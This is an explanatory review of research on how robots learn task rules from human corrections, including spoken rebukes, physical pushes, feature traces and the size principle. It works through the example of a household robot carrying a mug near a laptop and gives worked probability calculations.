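Coherence also supports some inferences that take too much computation to make. One required the agent to consider the possible colours of every block left on the table, roughly 2²⁰ combinations, and it kept running out of memory. An inference about the colours of blocks already in the tower took less computation, and it reduced average mistakes from 11.7 to 7.7 with two r₃ rules that allowed three blocks of a colour.

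### "No, do it gently"

The teacher in the block task always named the colours that mattered. Ana is more likely to say something like "no, slowly", which describes how to move but not which feature of the situation calls for it. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) studies corrections of this kind. Its running example is a table-wiping robot that has to rub hard and fast at marker pen but slowly and gently at spilled almonds.

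In a shorter version of the paper, Appelgren and Lascarides list three possible reasons for a correction such as "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The robot may not have realised that the substance was almonds. It may have recognised the almonds but not known the rule about them. Or it may have known the rule and wrongly believed it was wiping gently and slowly. More than one of these can be true at once.

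Each error needs a different fix. If Ana says "no, slowly", the robot may have to check whether the mug is full, learn that full mugs need slow movements, or change its idea of what "slowly" means. A robot that always assumes it lacked a rule will add a new one even when it only needed to check whether the mug was full.

"No, do it gently" leaves the first two errors harder to pin down, because it doesn't mention the almonds. The experiments replaced substances with coloured shapes. When the agent hears "no, do it quickly" about a red square, the rule may be that red squares need quick movements, that all red things do, or that all squares do. The agent keeps two counts for each candidate, α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against, and its confidence in the rule is

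α / (α + β)

The correction adds 1 to α for all three candidates. Suppose both counts started at 1, so each candidate is now at 2/3. If the agent later moves slowly for a red heart and the teacher says "yes", the rule about all red things gains 1 in β and falls to 1/2, while the other two stay at 2/3. When the agent is unsure whether something is red, it adds a fraction instead of 1.

The agent's actions were points in a space of speed, energy and direction, drawn on a screen as curves. It could recognise shapes but had to learn the colours and which speeds or energies the teacher's adverbs described. Each experiment had five trials, each with its own rules and 100 situations. The teacher always gave complete corrections in the first experiment, but gave about half of them only partially in the second. The table gives the average number of mistakes per trial, with standard deviations.

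| Agent | Some corrections partial | All corrections complete |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 31 ± 18 | 16 ± 11 |
| Uses only "yes" and "no" | 16 ± 8 | 10 ± 5 |
| Uses everything the teacher says | 11 ± 4 | 5 ± 2 |

In both experiments, the agent made about five more mistakes in 100 situations when it ignored everything but "yes" and "no". Using the rest of the teacher's words prevented 31% of the mistakes when some corrections were partial and half of them when all were complete. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because even the random agent made nearly twice as many mistakes in the first, so the rise from 5 to 11 mistakes doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the reason.

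The figures probably overstate how much information a bare "no" loses. The agent that used only "yes" and "no" stored each situation as its own tiny category and never learned that many shades count as red, so a better learner might have got more out of the same feedback. The task was also very abstract, as Appelgren and Lascarides acknowledge, with a simulated teacher and no physical robot. The experiment supports adding a word or two after the "no", but it can't be used to predict how many mistakes those words would prevent at a desk.

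Appelgren and Lascarides also tested an agent that used the teacher's words but did not infer from "no, gently" that the last movement was not gentle. It averaged 22 mistakes in the experiment with partial corrections, more than the agent that ignored the words. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that it may have lacked the confidence to learn from positive examples alone.

### Teachers who miss things

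All these agents assumed that the teacher would object to every mistake as soon as it happened. Ana will miss some because she is working, and she may look up and object to something the robot did ten seconds ago. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021), the teacher of a block-stacking agent makes both kinds of error.

The researchers separate two things that the earlier agent treated as one. The agent can observe that the teacher uttered a correction right after its move, written TC(a, u), but it has to infer whether the correction coherently fits that move, written CC(a, u). The probability P(TC | CC) links the two and represents the teacher's reliability. For example, she might fail to speak after 10% of the moves she should correct and object after 5% of the moves that were fine.

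With those rates, how confidently the robot should apply a rebuke to its latest move depends on how often it breaks rules. Suppose one in five of its moves breaks a rule. After a rebuke, the probability that the latest move broke one is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 82%. If only one move in fifty breaks a rule, the probability drops to about 27%, and the robot should consider earlier moves before it learns anything about the latest one. Ana probably objects to far fewer than 5% of harmless moves, but a robot that makes few mistakes still has more reason to ask, "Do you mean what I just did?"

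The experiments compared an agent that allowed for the teacher's errors with one that took every correction at face value. When the teacher missed only the subtler violations, where a move used up blocks that the agent would need later, the corrections she did give were still reliable, and the two agents did equally well. Both made more mistakes than with a perfect teacher, but they seemed to end up about as competent.

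Misplaced corrections did more harm. When the teacher both missed obvious violations and objected to acceptable moves, the trusting agent sometimes failed to learn the task and ended up acting almost at random. The other agent's results were much more consistent, but Appelgren and Lascarides had given it the teacher's true error rates. A household robot like Ana's would have to estimate her error rates, perhaps from how often she withdraws an objection.

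### The different jobs of "no"

So far, every "no" has been a correction, but people also say "no" to deny a statement or reject an offer. If the robot asks whether the mug is empty and Ana says "no", she is denying that it is empty. If the robot offers her a biscuit and she says "no", she is turning it down. She hasn't forbidden anything in either case, so a robot that treats every "no" as a rebuke will infer rules that nobody intended.

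Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, recorded how people use such words with a robot. Ten native English speakers, asked to imagine the childlike humanoid iCub as a two-year-old, taught it the names of shapes printed on boxes. The robot smiled and reached for some boxes, and frowned and turned away from others. Each person had five sessions of about five minutes. In the first three, some boxes were forbidden, and participants were supposed to push the robot's arm back if it reached for one.

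The researchers sorted 946 utterances that contained a negative word. The table shows the four most common types, along with general bans, which came sixth.

| Type | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of what the robot is doing | "No, you can't touch that" | 200 |
| Statement about what the robot wants | "No, you don't like fish" | 173 |
| Question about what the robot wants | "You don't like apples?" | 170 |
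| Denial of a fact | "No, it's not a hedgehog!" | 104 |
| General ban, or "disallowance" | "You can't have this one" | 65 |

Only 28% of the utterances were prohibitions or general bans, even though the experiment was designed to produce them. Prohibitions about the robot's current action outnumbered general bans by about three to one. This is only weak evidence that most rebukes are one-off orders, because the forbidden boxes changed from session to session and participants had little reason to state lasting rules. Someone who wants to teach a lasting rule may also choose more general wording, such as "we don't do that".

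The most useful clue to what a "no" is doing is what came just before it. Förster and colleagues first sorted utterances by whether they responded to something the other party had said, and two people who classified the same utterances agreed well (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). This fits the coherence account. A "no" usually answers the question or objects to the movement that came before it. It is harder to interpret when a robot asks "Have you finished with this?" while lifting the mug, because Ana's "no" does both.

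Tone helps a little. The researchers measured which word stood out most in each utterance by its pitch, energy and length. A negative word stood out in 60.5% of prohibitions, 41.5% of general bans and 31.7% of denials. If a robot already knows that an utterance is some kind of ban, a prominent negative word raises the probability that the ban concerns its current action from 75% to about 82%, which isn't enough to rule out a lasting rule.

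The robot itself learned to say "no" by linking the most prominent word in an utterance with what it was sensing and "feeling" at the time. Förster and colleagues expected physical restraint to put it in a negative state, so that it would connect "no" with frustration and later use the word to refuse things. In this experiment, only about 30% of its negative utterances suited the situation. In a companion experiment without forbidden boxes, the figure was 65% to 70%. (Both figures are rough, because the people judging the robot's utterances agreed only moderately.)

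The recordings suggest why. In 46% of prohibitions the participants didn't restrain the robot, and in another 12% they spoke before they touched it. Only 18% came while they were holding its arm back. The robot often heard "no" while it was happily reaching for a box, so it linked the word with wanting things. A robot that learned from Ana's rebuke by association alone could make a similar mistake, because she says "don't" while its task is going well by its own measure. It needs to treat the word as a judgment on its action, not as a label for its state when she spoke.

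### Which mug, and which "that"

Even when the robot knows that Ana is forbidding something, it may not know which object she means. Suppose it is holding her half-full mug in one hand and a notebook in the other, both above the laptop, and she says, "Don't hold that there." The grammar and timing of her sentence fit both objects equally well. A norm they both know, such as keeping drinks away from electronics, makes the mug the better guess.

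The calculation is the same as before. If "that" is equally likely to mean either object, and Ana would object to the mug with probability 0.6 but to the notebook with probability only 0.05, the probability that she means the mug is 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92%. The same reasoning works for "the mug" when there are two on the desk. If Ana says "Careful with the mug" as the robot wipes around them, she more likely means the full one. She can also save the robot the calculation by giving a reason, as in "Don't, that's Casey's!"

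This reasoning helps the robot interpret Ana's words, but it is risky as a way to learn from them. The robot took the rebuke to be about the mug because it already believed in the rule about drinks. If it then treats that reading as certain and counts the rebuke as new evidence for the rule, it uses the same belief twice. It should keep both readings open, giving the notebook an 8% probability, and update its beliefs about the object and the rule together.

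It will also be wrong when Ana's concern is unusual. Perhaps the ink in the notebook is still wet, and she doesn't want it dripping on the keys. The robot would put down the mug, keep holding the notebook over the laptop, and conclude from her next objection that it hadn't moved the mug far enough.

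## Finding the feature that made the act wrong

Once the robot has worked out that Ana means the mug, it still has to find what was wrong with how it carried the mug. When she spoke, the mug was over her laptop, but it was also high above the desk, slightly tilted and moving fast. Roboticists have worked out the mathematics of this step for physical corrections, in which a person moves the robot's arm. Such a correction is easier to learn from than a spoken rebuke because it shows the robot a better path, but it is still ambiguous because even a small one changes several features at once.

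### From a push to new weights

A robot arm built to work near people usually gives way to a push and then returns to its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong weights. Their paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, brings together methods they first published in 2017 and 2018.

The robot first turns the push into a whole path. It treats its planned path like an elastic band with fixed ends and bends it in the direction of the push. The bent path is its guess at what the person wanted. Write Φ_R for the features of the planned path and Φ_H for those of the bent one. The weights θ are costs here, so the robot tries to keep θ · Φ low (earlier sections used rewards, which have the opposite sign). The robot then looks for new weights θ′ that make the bent path cheaper than the planned one without straying far from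 the old weights. It does this by maximizing

−θ′ · (Φ_H − Φ_R) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

The first term is the amount by which the bent path is cheaper, and the second is a penalty for changing the weights. A larger α means that the robot trusts its old weights less. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, write in this form:

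θ′ = θ − α(Φ_H − Φ_R)

If the push increased a feature, that feature becomes cheaper. If the push reduced it, it becomes more expensive.

Suppose Ana thinks the robot is carrying her mug too high, so she pushes the arm down. Her push lowers the mug by 0.8 units, but it also moves it 0.3 closer to the laptop and tilts it by 0.1. The table shows the result with α = 1 and invented starting weights.

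| Feature | Change | Old weight | New weight, all updated | New weight, largest change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the desk | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nearness to the laptop | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tilt | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the robot updates all three weights, it learns to keep the mug low, as Ana wanted, but its weight on avoiding the laptop also falls by more than half. A second push like this one would take that weight to −0.1, and the robot would start to prefer routes near the laptop.

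This kind of learning reduces the work of correcting a robot. Losey and colleagues asked ten people to correct an arm that was about to spill a cup, carry it too high or carry it over a laptop. People used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it only yielded to their pushes. They also rated the learning arm as better at understanding them, but not as more predictable. However, the arm had only one feature weight to learn in each task, so nobody could accidentally teach it the wrong one.

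### One feature at a time

In the last column of the table, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, a rule Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2018. If Ana wanted to change only the height weight, her ideal push would change the path's features just as replanning with a new height weight would. The robot should therefore pick the weight whose effect best matches her push. Calculating those effects takes too long during a movement, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The best match is then the weight of the feature that changed most.

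Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two methods behaved identically.

The researchers then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm carrying a cup. In one task, the arm's only error was carrying the cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and told them which update method the robot was using.

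The one-feature rule did better when both height and angle needed correcting, and its final weights were closer to the true ones. When only height was wrong, the rule protected the correct angle, but the robot ended up with a worse height than when it updated everything. In both tasks, the rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo. It made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed, or to the overall quality of the path the arm took.

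The rule limited to one feature did best even when two were wrong. The limit applies to each time step, so people could fix the angle and then the height, and they knew that the robot worked this way. Ana wouldn't know, and she might push the mug down and away from the laptop in one movement because she wants both changes. If height falls by 0.5 and nearness to the laptop by 0.45, the robot changes only the height weight. Unless she pushes again, it may later carry her coffee low over the keyboard.

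The earlier methods treat each push as separate evidence, even when the person makes the second push to finish or repair the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from the whole sequence.

The one-feature rule also depends on which units the robot uses. Suppose Ana's push lowers the mug by 8 centimetres and tilts it by 20 degrees. In those units, tilt changed more. If the robot records angles in radians, the same push tilts the mug by only 0.35, so height changed more.

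Losey and colleagues avoid this by rescaling their features to have the same sensitivity. That works for two or three features a researcher has chosen carefully, but someone still has to choose the ranges. If height can vary by 50 centimetres, a drop of 8 centimetres counts as 0.16. A tilt of 20 degrees counts as 0.11 if the full range is 180 degrees, but 0.22 if it is 90. The chosen range therefore determines which weight the robot changes.

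### When no known feature explains the push

Both methods assume that the robot already has the feature the person cares about. Suppose Ana pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, and the robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also happens to lower the mug a little. The robot has a feature for height, so it learns to carry mugs lower but still comes too close to her.

Bobu and colleagues give the robot a way to notice this. It asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the changes it can measure. If Ana had wanted the mug lower, she would have pushed straight down. Let u be her push, u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k the number of directions in which she could push. The robot's estimate of how well its features explain the push is

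β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose Ana pushes 3 units away from herself and 1 unit down, so ‖u‖² = 10. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the mug just as far, so ‖u*‖² = 1. With two directions, β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If she had only wanted the mug lower and her hand had slipped 0.3 units sideways, ‖u‖² would have been 1.09 and β̂ about 11, a hundred times higher.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability, p, that its features explain the push, and shrinks the update accordingly:

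θ′ = θ − α p (Φ_H − Φ_R)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing. The full calculation of p also depends on the feature changes and the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically. It also needs examples to know which values of β̂ are typical of each case. Bobu and colleagues got these by asking 12 people to correct a particular feature of a robot arm's movement, then calculating β̂ both with and without that feature in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher with the feature.

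In a second experiment, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot followed the requested path significantly more closely than a robot that learned from every push. When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning by the cautious robot, though they didn't feel that it understood the task any better. Their impression seems right, because the robot had only left its weights unchanged.

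Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues call this estimate situational confidence and extend it to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they tried to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Confidence was low for every set of weights when they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for.

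That changed when people began from a different position. Some of the routes that kept coffee away from a person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the correction was about the laptop. This problem would be common at a desk. Ana sits right in front of her laptop, so a route that avoids one will often avoid the other, and the robot will have no sign that it is missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on what one correction can show. The more features a robot has, the more likely one of them will fit a push by chance.

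Low confidence can also result from a clumsy push by the person, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. It also can't identify which feature is missing, so the robot has to get that information elsewhere.

### Asking for the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for several "feature traces" when its confidence falls below a threshold. In a trace, the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about her laptop, Ana would guide the arm from above the laptop to a distance she was comfortable with. She would repeat this in different directions and from different heights.

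A trace contains a lot of information because every earlier point should score higher than every later one. The average trace had 39 points, which gives 741 comparisons. A neural network, φ, learns to score any arm position s from these pairs, using

P(s scores higher than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The formula allows for an unsteady hand that puts a few pairs in the wrong order. The network also learns to give similar scores to all the starting points, and likewise to all the end points. The robot then adds φ to its list of features with an initial weight of zero, and uses the earlier push that it couldn't explain to set the weight.

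The researchers compared this with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. Each method had to learn about a laptop, a table or a person's personal space from up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward with every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations were longer. This makes sense because a demonstration doesn't separate what matters from how much it matters, and it rarely passes through the places the person wants the robot to avoid.

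Twelve people without experience of the method then taught the same three features in a simulator, and an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. Their features were less accurate than an expert's, though much closer to those than to random features, and they still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Ana would have to work out for herself that distance from the laptop was the problem and think of movements that show it. That is fairly easy for a laptop, but it's hard to see how she would lead an arm from "rude" to "polite". A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to robots that learn several features, one at a time, before they learn how to combine them.

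Ten traces are also a lot to ask of someone who has given only a short rebuke. FLEX, the system from MIT and New York University, instead uses a language model to generate candidate features from the person's correction.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Traces made by moving the arm have the same ambiguity as pushes. As the arm moves away from the laptop, it may also move away from a cup beside the laptop and from the edge of the table, and this will happen in every trace that starts in the same place. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion is acceptable. If Ana slides her laptop out from under the mug's path, the robot's speed, height, tilt and distance from everything else on the desk stay the same.

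Ngui and colleagues collect these edits in extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a laptop without risk. Their system, FERRET, can learn from edits as well as from movements of the arm. They tried one "relational" model and two "graph" models. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The graph models work out the relations between the objects and the gripper from their positions. The researchers compared all three with the original network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* in three simulated scenarios.

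In the simplest scenario, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. All the models learned this from movements of the arm, though one needed more data. When trained on edits instead, the graph models marked far too wide an area as forbidden, and only the relational model learned much the same feature as it had from the arm movements.

In the next scenario, which is closer to Ana's desk, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot didn't need to avoid the cup. No model could learn from the arm's movements that only the laptop mattered. They all learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, which would be wrong as soon as either one moved. When the laptop moved in the traces and the cup stayed in place, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature. The graph models again treated too wide an area as off limits, and the original network never connected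 the feature with the laptop.

In the last scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The researchers added "no preference" traces, which mark every point on a path as equally acceptable. The graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup, while the original network treated both cups alike because it had no information about whether they were open. This scenario used arm movements, so it is stronger evidence for including objects' attributes in the model than for editing the scene.

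The results are preliminary. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran each comparison with five random seeds. They entered the types and attributes of objects by hand, and they have not yet studied whether ordinary people would choose to edit a scene at all. Their claim that only the moved object can explain an edit is slightly too strong, because sliding the laptop away from the mug may also bring it nearer to Ana.

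### Learning without a corrected path

A spoken rebuke identifies the wrong path, which gives its features, Φ_R, but it doesn't supply a corrected path with features Φ_H. Without the difference between the two, the update rule can't determine which weights to change or in which direction.

The robot could look for a better moment within its own movement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) does this using 876 physical corrections from 120 people. One version of the method assumes that a movement gets steadily worse until the person steps in, while another assumes that it improves to a peak and then gets worse. Either way, the robot can compare earlier moments with later ones, much as it compares points on a feature trace.

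Suppose Ana let the turn pass but rebuked the robot later, and between those two moments the mug's nearness to the laptop rose by 0.7 while its height and tilt barely changed. Treating the turn as the better moment raises the laptop weight by 0.7α. But the mug also got nearer to the kitchen, so a robot with a feature for that would learn to avoid the kitchen too. The one-feature rule might help here, though it would still depend on how the features are scaled.

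Wang and Fitzgerald found that comparisons from before the intervention were good for predicting when people would step in, while comparisons with the corrected path were particularly good for inferring their goal. A rebuke provides only the first kind. If the result extends to speech, which they did not test, Ana's robot may get better at predicting her next objection than at working out what she wants.

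Situational confidence has to be calculated differently for a spoken rebuke, because words have no direction or force to compare with an ideal push. The robot can include "something I have no feature for" among its hypotheses. Suppose a robot that has features only for height, tilt and speed carries the mug over the laptop low, level and slowly, and Ana still objects. Its prior was 10% for an unknown problem and 30% for each of its three features. Because height, tilt and speed were all normal, the probability of her rebuke is only 0.02 if any one of them was the problem, compared with 0.2 if the problem was unknown. The probability of an unknown problem is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 3 × 0.006), or about 53%. These numbers are invented, and a real robot would have to learn them. The robot should then ask her what was wrong before it changes any weights.

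The robot can also produce the missing path itself. After it moves the mug back, it can try a route around the laptop at the same height, speed and tilt. If Ana accepts the new route, the robot has a Φ_H that differs from Φ_R in little except the distance from the laptop and the length of the route. If the robot had also slowed down and lowered the mug, her acceptance could have been due to the distance, the speed or the height. Her silence would be only weak evidence of acceptance. If she objects again, the robot can infer that keeping away from the laptop wasn't enough, and it can slow down or lower the mug next.

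## How far to extend a rule from a few rebukes

Suppose the robot takes the mug around the laptop, Ana goes back to work, and the robot concludes that she minded the mug being over the laptop. It still has to decide which other objects not to carry over it. The narrowest rule covers only that mug. A wider rule covers all four of Ana's mugs, including that one, and a still wider rule covers all twenty mugs, cups and glasses in the house. All three rules forbid what the robot did, so it can't rule out any of them from the rebuke alone.

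The robot could start with the narrowest rule and widen it when Ana objects again, or start with the widest rule and add conditions as it learns what she doesn't mind. The main argument for starting narrow comes from research on how people learn words and moral rules, and it depends on who chose the examples.

### The argument for a narrow rule

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) examines how people learn the meaning of a word from a few examples. Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, both meanings still fit, but four Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if "fep" meant "dog".

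The size principle puts a number on this coincidence. If a teacher picks each example at random from the cases a rule covers, the probability of getting n particular examples, X, under hypothesis h is

P(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

or zero if any example falls outside h. A rule covering four mugs would produce Ana's half-full one a quarter of the time, and a rule covering twenty vessels would produce it one time in twenty. With equal priors, the three rules have weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/20. Dividing by their total, 1.3, gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. The table shows how a second rebuke would change them.

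| What Ana has objected to | That mug only | Her four mugs | All twenty vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her half-full mug | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The same mug twice | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| Her half-full mug, then another of her mugs | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Her half-full mug, then a guest's glass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that learns this way widens its rule only as far as a new rebuke requires, and it gives more weight to a narrow rule each time the same case comes up again.

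These results depend on the priors as well as the sizes. After one rebuke, the widest rule would be more probable than the narrowest if the robot had thought it more than twenty times as likely beforehand. Mitchell's point that a learner needs prior assumptions also applies here. Xu and Tenenbaum note that with equal priors for every possible set of objects, the size principle would always favour the set containing just the examples.

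### Acts and outcomes

Ana might mean that the robot must not carry liquid over the laptop, or that it must make sure no liquid is ever there. Under the second rule, the robot would have to stop Ana from reaching across the keyboard with her own cup. Most everyday rules are "act-based", like the first. For example, someone who must not steal doesn't usually have to stop other people from stealing.

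Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain why people read rules this way from very little evidence. A rule against producing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against producing or allowing it, so the act-based rule is the smaller hypothesis. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the reasoning with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting anything above a five. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but if there is one die of each kind, the probability that she picked the six-sided one is about 83%.

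In the 2016 research, participants inferred that the rule was act-based from a single example in which someone caused the outcome on purpose. Under the size principle, one example is weak evidence because it changes the odds between two rules only by the ratio of their sizes. So the participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw the example.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this expectation may come from an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like, which people form from the rules they have already learned. In their first study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing its outcome. In the second study, learning three rules of this kind had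 a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had read about real kinds of law that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These studies show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it. People could be born expecting act-based rules and still adjust when they meet other kinds.

Ana's robot could learn the same sort of thing about her. Suppose it keeps one count of her rules that turned out wide and another of those that turned out narrow, and starts both at 1. After one wide rule, it would give the next rule a 2/3 chance of being wide, and after three, a 4/5 chance. This would help most with a person's fifth or sixth rebuke and not at all with the first.

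May objects that many of the ways people wrong each other are omissions or side effects, such as unanswered emails, forgotten birthdays and unwashed dishes. Nichols's theory allows for rules against these when the evidence supports them. But a household robot will often be rebuked for leaving dishes unwashed, and if it strongly expects rules to forbid only acts, it will be slow to learn that leaving them was the problem. May also points out that parents seldom spell out the exceptions to rules such as "don't lie". He thinks children probably learn the exceptions partly from good and bad experiences and partly by thinking them over.

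Nativists, who believe that some moral knowledge is innate, have a more basic objection. As Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, the nativist John Mikhail emphasises that people make fine distinctions nobody taught them, such as when there is a duty to rescue someone and which risks are unreasonable. Young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules, and what they do get is mostly "no!" or "don't!".

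The size principle doesn't fully answer this objection, because it only chooses between rules that the learner can already formulate. Suppose Ana's real rule is that the robot shouldn't carry coffee over the laptop when there is an easy way around. To apply this rule, the robot has to compare its route with the alternatives and judge whether any of them is easy. A robot that considers only lists of forbidden objects will never infer this rule, however many rebukes it hears.

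### Do people follow the size principle?

Partington and colleagues tested the principle with rules that might apply to one group of people or to everyone. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the four conditions, two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived there, and about 35% of each group wore, say, a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. The question was whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

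With four examples and equal priors, the odds in favour of the wider rule are β⁴, where β is the labelled group's share of the island's population. If that share is 20%, the odds are 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The table compares the predictions with how often adults extended the rule to the other group.

| Labelled group's share of the island | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
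| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 |

People read the rule more narrowly when the violations came from a smaller group, in line with the size principle, but they still read it far more widely than the formula predicts. Among 120 children, the 7- and 8-year-olds also took group size into account, while the 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

Partington and colleagues conclude that people use the size principle but initially favour inclusive rules, but a single prior can't explain their figures. If the observed shares are treated as degrees of belief, people would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wider rule to reach 0.28 in the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to reach 0.48 in the last. People seem to have given the four examples much less weight than the formula does. Perhaps some of them didn't see the examples as a random sample of everyone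 breaking the rule.

### Who chose the example

Whether the size principle applies to Ana's rebuke turns on the same question. The formula assumes that someone who knows the rule picked the example from the cases it covers. Ana did not pick the mug. The robot picked it, perhaps because it was nearest, and she reacted to what she saw. The probability of what happened is therefore

P(mug, rebuke | h) = P(mug) × P(rebuke | mug, h)

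The first factor is the chance that the robot would carry that mug over the laptop. The robot didn't know Ana's rule, so this chance is the same whichever rule she has. The second is the chance that she objects when she sees it. All three rules forbid the act, so if she enforces them equally, this chance is also the same. Both factors cancel, and each rule keeps its original probability of one third. The 77% probability for the narrowest rule came entirely from the assumption that Ana had chosen the example.

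Psychologists call the two situations strong sampling, in which examples are drawn from the true cases of the rule, and weak sampling, in which examples are drawn from everything that might have happened and then labeled. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge in their paper on word learning that the size principle depends on the assumption that examples are random. In a second paper from 2007, they tested whether people notice the difference between the two kinds of sampling. Each participant saw three objects with the same new name, all of one narrow type. In one condition a teacher chose all three, and in the other the teacher chose one and the learner guessed the other two. As predicted, people applied the name more narrowly when the teacher chose all three.

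That experiment included only 14 adults (and 24 children), so its estimate of the effect was very imprecise. For the adults, the difference between the conditions was 1.49 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment five times with new participants in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. In the first replication, an online study with 195 participants in the analysis, the difference was 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Across all five replications, Lewis and Frank did find the effect, but it was smaller than in the original. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) report in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* that even infants take account of how someone drew a sample.

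So people appear to make this distinction, but only weakly. A robot can make it much more reliably because it has a record of which acts it chose. If Ana later picks up a glass and a vase and says "not these either", she is choosing examples, so the robot can use the size principle for those two objects, but it shouldn't use it for the mug.

This is also a problem for the explanation of act-based rules. Parents mostly respond to things children chose to do, so a child who hears "don't!" after hitting someone has no more reason than Ana's robot to treat the incident as a random draw from everything the rule covers. But if the rule were about outcomes, parents would also scold children for standing by while a brother hit someone, and they seldom do. The child may therefore be right to infer an act-based rule, but the inference would rest on what parents don't scold children for, not on the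 size principle.

### What silence adds

Ana's silence can narrow the rule in the same way. Suppose that, on three days before the rebuke, the robot carried a guest's glass over the laptop while Ana was at her desk, and she said nothing. Only the widest rule, which covers all twenty vessels, forbids this. If Ana objects to 70% of the violations that happen near her, the probability that she would stay silent all three times under that rule is 0.3³, or 0.027. Under the two narrower rules, she had nothing to object to, so the odds of the widest rule against either of them fall to 0.027 of what they were.

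Everything depends on where the 70% comes from. The table starts with equal probabilities and shows the result under three assumptions about Ana.

| Assumption | Probability of three silences under the widest rule | That mug only | Her four mugs | All twenty vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She objects to 70% of violations, independently | 0.027 | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| She objects to all three or none, with a 70% chance of objecting | 0.3 | 43% | 43% | 13% |
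| She objects to 10% of violations, independently | 0.729 | 37% | 37% | 27% |

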